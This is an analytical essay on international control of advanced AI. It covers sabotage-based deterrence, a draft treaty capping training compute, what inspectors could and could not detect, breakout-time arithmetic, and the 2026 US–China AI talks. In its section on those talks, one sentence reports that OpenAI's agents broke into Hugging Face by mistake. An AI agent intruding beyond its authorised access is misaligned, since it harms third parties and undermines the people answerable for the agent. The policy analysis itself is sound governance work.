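By the time AI systems do research on their own, a rival may have very little time to respond. Progress towards that point is gradual, so no single step seems to justify an attack. A state could draw the line earlier, at the abilities that make recursive self-improvement possible. But a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so an earlier line would cover a lot of ordinary development. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can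 make a model more capable after training it.

The dispute over Anthropic's research speed suggests that it would be hard to tell from abroad whether a developer had crossed a threshold. METR had months of access to the company's records and staff, and people could still disagree about whether its AI had reached "dramatic acceleration". A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, and its government would have to decide whether to attack based on that information.

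Hendrycks and his co-authors expected the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have strong reason to resist such blackmail.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers who notice damage to a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's projects and carried on with their own, though MIRI acknowledges that these games are a limited sample.

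The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a state that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds. RAND researchers quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a state that halts loses its programme anyway. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, halting is worth 0, and sabotage only destroys the project, so that the state loses the 10 it has spent. The state should then race unless the chance that sabotage succeeds is above about 91 percent.

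Now suppose that a state also loses 400 to wider attacks if its rival discovers its project. It should then race only if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. This threat is much stronger, but the rival would have to be willing to start a conflict that would hurt it too. Deterrence theorists call the first kind of threat denial and the second punishment. MIRI worries that MAIM begins as denial and would have to turn into punishment to work.

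Any leader would also be far less certain of the numbers than these examples assume. Nobody knows how large an advantage superintelligence would give, how likely its makers are to lose control of it, or whether sabotage would lead to war. MIRI notes that this uncertainty could make leaders cautious or convince them they must act before their rival does.

### The case for threatening anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, since states would spy on one another's projects and consider sabotage anyway. They think it is safer for states to discuss in advance what would alarm them and agree on a ladder of responses. This is a reasonable defence of talking about red lines. But they also expect states to become more accepting of sabotage, which would make an attack based on faulty intelligence more likely.

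They say that by most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also say the red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The law also relies on imprecise words such as "reasonable".

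The power grid is a convenient example because everyone would notice if it failed. Vagueness does less harm when people can see what happened and argue about how serious it was, which may not be possible with AI research. Courts also decide what "reasonable" means after hearing evidence from both sides, and no court has this role between the United States and China.

The best argument for MAIM may be that it can be useful without stopping a determined rival. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research. It may also choose slower, less alarming methods. If it refuses every request for inspection and keeps strengthening its defences, its rivals learn something about its intentions. These effects would slow a race but fall far short of halting it.

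Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a route to agreement, since states are unlikely to accept inspections without a strong reason. MIRI wants states to move the red line to something they can observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A red line there would forbid much more, including useful AI. But if both sides adopted limits on chips and inspections to check them, the deterrent threat would begin to resemble a treaty's enforcement clause.

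### A treaty against premature superintelligence

Researchers at the same institute later drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop the development of more capable general AI until the world could continue safely. People could keep using today's safe applications in the meantime.

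The treaty's central provision would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. It would allow smaller runs above 10²² only under monitoring. It would also cap additional training of an existing model at 10²³, because a developer could otherwise evade the limit on new models by improving an old one.

To enforce this, the coalition would track chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic 40 percent of their maximum speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a single cluster below the limit isn't much of a danger. A hundred such clusters could do it in about 18 days if someone could link them efficiently.

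The limits on chips and training wouldn't be enough if researchers found ways to build more capable AI with less computing power. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as better methods of training across scattered machines. This is probably its most intrusive part, because governments would have to forbid some academic work and watch the people able to do it. Reviewers may also disagree about whether a method is harmless or a breakthrough.

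Like other caps on computing power, the treaty doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is dangerous. It still includes the threat that members could act against a state that appeared to be heading toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist.

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would find chips and large buildings much easier to monitor than ideas.

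| What the treaty limits | What inspectors could see | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | The output of a few advanced factories, and sales of the machines they need | A small secret factory, though probably one making worse chips |
| Existing chips | Chips in registered data centres | Chips that somebody bought or smuggled before the register began |
| Large training runs | A data centre's power use, heat, network connections and job records | Training that the operator labels as serving customers |
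| Models | The files that a developer declares | Copies of the weights, which fit on a few storage drives |
| Research | Publications, hiring and reports from whistleblowers | A new method known to a handful of people |

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories rely on, so a coalition that included the Dutch government could watch new production fairly closely. Existing chips would be harder to track, because millions of powerful ones are already in use and nobody has a complete list of where they are.

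An inspector who knows where a chip is may not know who is using it. Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centres in other countries, a practice that Washington moved to restrict in November 2026. Inspectors would also need to tell training from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks from outside like answering customers. Job records would help, and inspectors could check them by repeating a small part of a run, but they would have to do so without learning company or government secrets.

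Inspectors don't have to find every hidden chip. If a cheating state needs 50,000 of them to make useful progress, a few hundred missing from the register don't matter much. The state also has to keep the builders, electricity suppliers and engineers quiet. Whether imperfect inspection is good enough depends on how quickly a secret project could give the state a lead.

### Breakout time

In arms control, breakout time is how long a violator would need to obtain a weapon. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. These limits extended the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran could still break the deal, but others would probably find out and respond before it had the material.

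Some advocates of an AI pause want to set its limits in the same way. They would cap capability at a level from which even a skilled, well-funded team would need a long time to build a gravely dangerous system. One version aims for two to three years, in the hope that the actual time is at least one year. A model could therefore be forbidden even if it were not gravely dangerous itself, because it would bring a violator too close to building one that was. The overseers could also lower the limit if someone published a better training method, even if that meant deleting the weights of existing models.

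Suppose a violator would need 18 months to gain a decisive lead, and the other side usually takes 6 months to detect a violation, 3 to agree on the evidence and 4 to make its response effective. The response would then take effect after 13 months, with 5 months to spare. If a better method let the violator work twice as fast, it would need only 9 months, and the response would come 4 months too late.

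Detection is a matter of chance. Suppose inspectors have a 15 percent chance each month of discovering a violation, and the response then takes 7 months. If the breakout time is 18 months, they must discover the violation within 11 months, and they have an 83 percent chance of doing so. If the breakout time is 9 months, they have only 2 months to discover it, and their chance falls to 28 percent.

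This changes the penalty needed to deter cheating. If a decisive lead is worth 100 to the violator and honouring the agreement is worth 0, a penalty of just over 20 is enough in the first case, but the second requires about 260. A long breakout time therefore makes a halt believable with punishments that states might impose. It also lets each side wait for good evidence instead of responding to every rumour.

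The comparison with uranium is optimistic in some ways. A capable AI model can help to develop the next one, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help to build better centrifuges. Breakout time may therefore shrink quickly as the permitted level rises, and estimates of it will be much less reliable. Iran also had no bomb when it signed, but the United States and China would already have their most capable models and most of their chips. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no inspector can recall them.

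Response time deserves as much attention as detection. A state that discovers cheating might want to resume its research, but if it has dismissed its researchers and dismantled its data centres, it will need months to catch up. Keeping both ready would let it respond faster, but would also shorten its breakout time and worry the other side.

The Iran deal also failed because the United States withdrew in 2018, even though international inspectors kept reporting that Iran was observing the main limits. Breakout calculations don't cover the risk of withdrawal. Iran then expanded its programme, and by early 2023 an American official put its breakout time at about 12 days. An AI agreement could likewise end because a new government no longer wanted it. A long breakout time would at least give the other side some warning, if the withdrawing state was within the limits when it left.

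### The US–China talks of 2026

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI, but they haven't agreed to halt anything. They held their first dialogue on it in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it.

Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also used different names, since President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

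Neither announcement defined "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would include a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion, and who would be at each end of the line. The channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by mistake, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington would need a fast way to tell Beijing it hadn't ordered an attack. States that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects would need the channel even more, because each would have reason to suspect the other of causing any serious failure.

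On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. That could eventually help them agree on what counts as a dangerous result. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

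After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. In China's vaguer account, Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

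TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither the US nor China has explained which military actions count as major or how anyone would check compliance. The understanding is wider than the one President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it restricts only how armies use AI, so a state could comply fully while building superintelligence as fast as possible.

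The follow-up dialogue was separate from the summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but whether it took place remains unconfirmed. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article published three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared rules on release would fall well short of a halt, but the two governments could compare them without revealing how their models work.

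The summit also did little to slow the competition. Three days before it, the American government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he also said people had to be careful with it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

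These talks are best understood as small early steps, like the alternating $10,000 payments in Schelling's example. Neither side has risked much, so neither has learned much about whether the other would keep a promise that required a large sacrifice. They would learn more from an incident channel that both sides used, and answered honestly even when the truth was embarrassing, than from another statement about human control.

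### Should one side pause first?

The AI Futures Project calls for American companies to pause before negotiating with China, which conflicts with Amodei's fear of losing the lead to an authoritarian state. Bessent also wants to keep the lead, which he calls the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

A pause could show China that the United States is serious, as mobilising troops can show resolve. Even an American government that intended to race could propose negotiations, hoping China would slow down, but it would be less willing to give up months of its lead.

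Whether the signal is worth the loss depends partly on how long the pause lasts. If the American lead is nine months, a three-month pause uses up about a third of it, assuming Chinese developers keep their pace. They might slow down, because some have relied heavily on training their models on American models' answers. A pause of a year or more could put Chinese developers ahead.

Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on how much it improves the chance of an agreement. Suppose the United States would lose 10 units of value by pausing for three months, and an agreement is worth 60 units more to it than a race. The pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an agreement by more than about 17 percentage points. If the United States would instead lose 40 units, the pause has to raise that chance by about 67 percentage points, and it is hard to believe any gesture could do that. People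 who think a small lead could decide who controls the world will therefore oppose a pause even if they agree that China might respond to it.

There is little evidence about how China would respond. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September overlapped with Xi's visit to Washington, but the company was repairing its own security and the government hadn't ordered it to stop. Chinese officials couldn't verify the pause and had no reason to treat it as an offer.

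An American pause would be a clearer signal if the government ordered it, let Chinese inspectors confirm it and stated what China had to do to extend it. A fixed end date would limit the loss if China did nothing. Leaving chip restrictions out of the announcement would also help, since Beijing could easily see them as an attempt to preserve the American lead during the pause. Confidence in that lead may make it easier for Washington to take the first step, and Chan thinks this confidence has already given Trump more freedom to approve talks. But a country confident of winning may also see less reason to stop.
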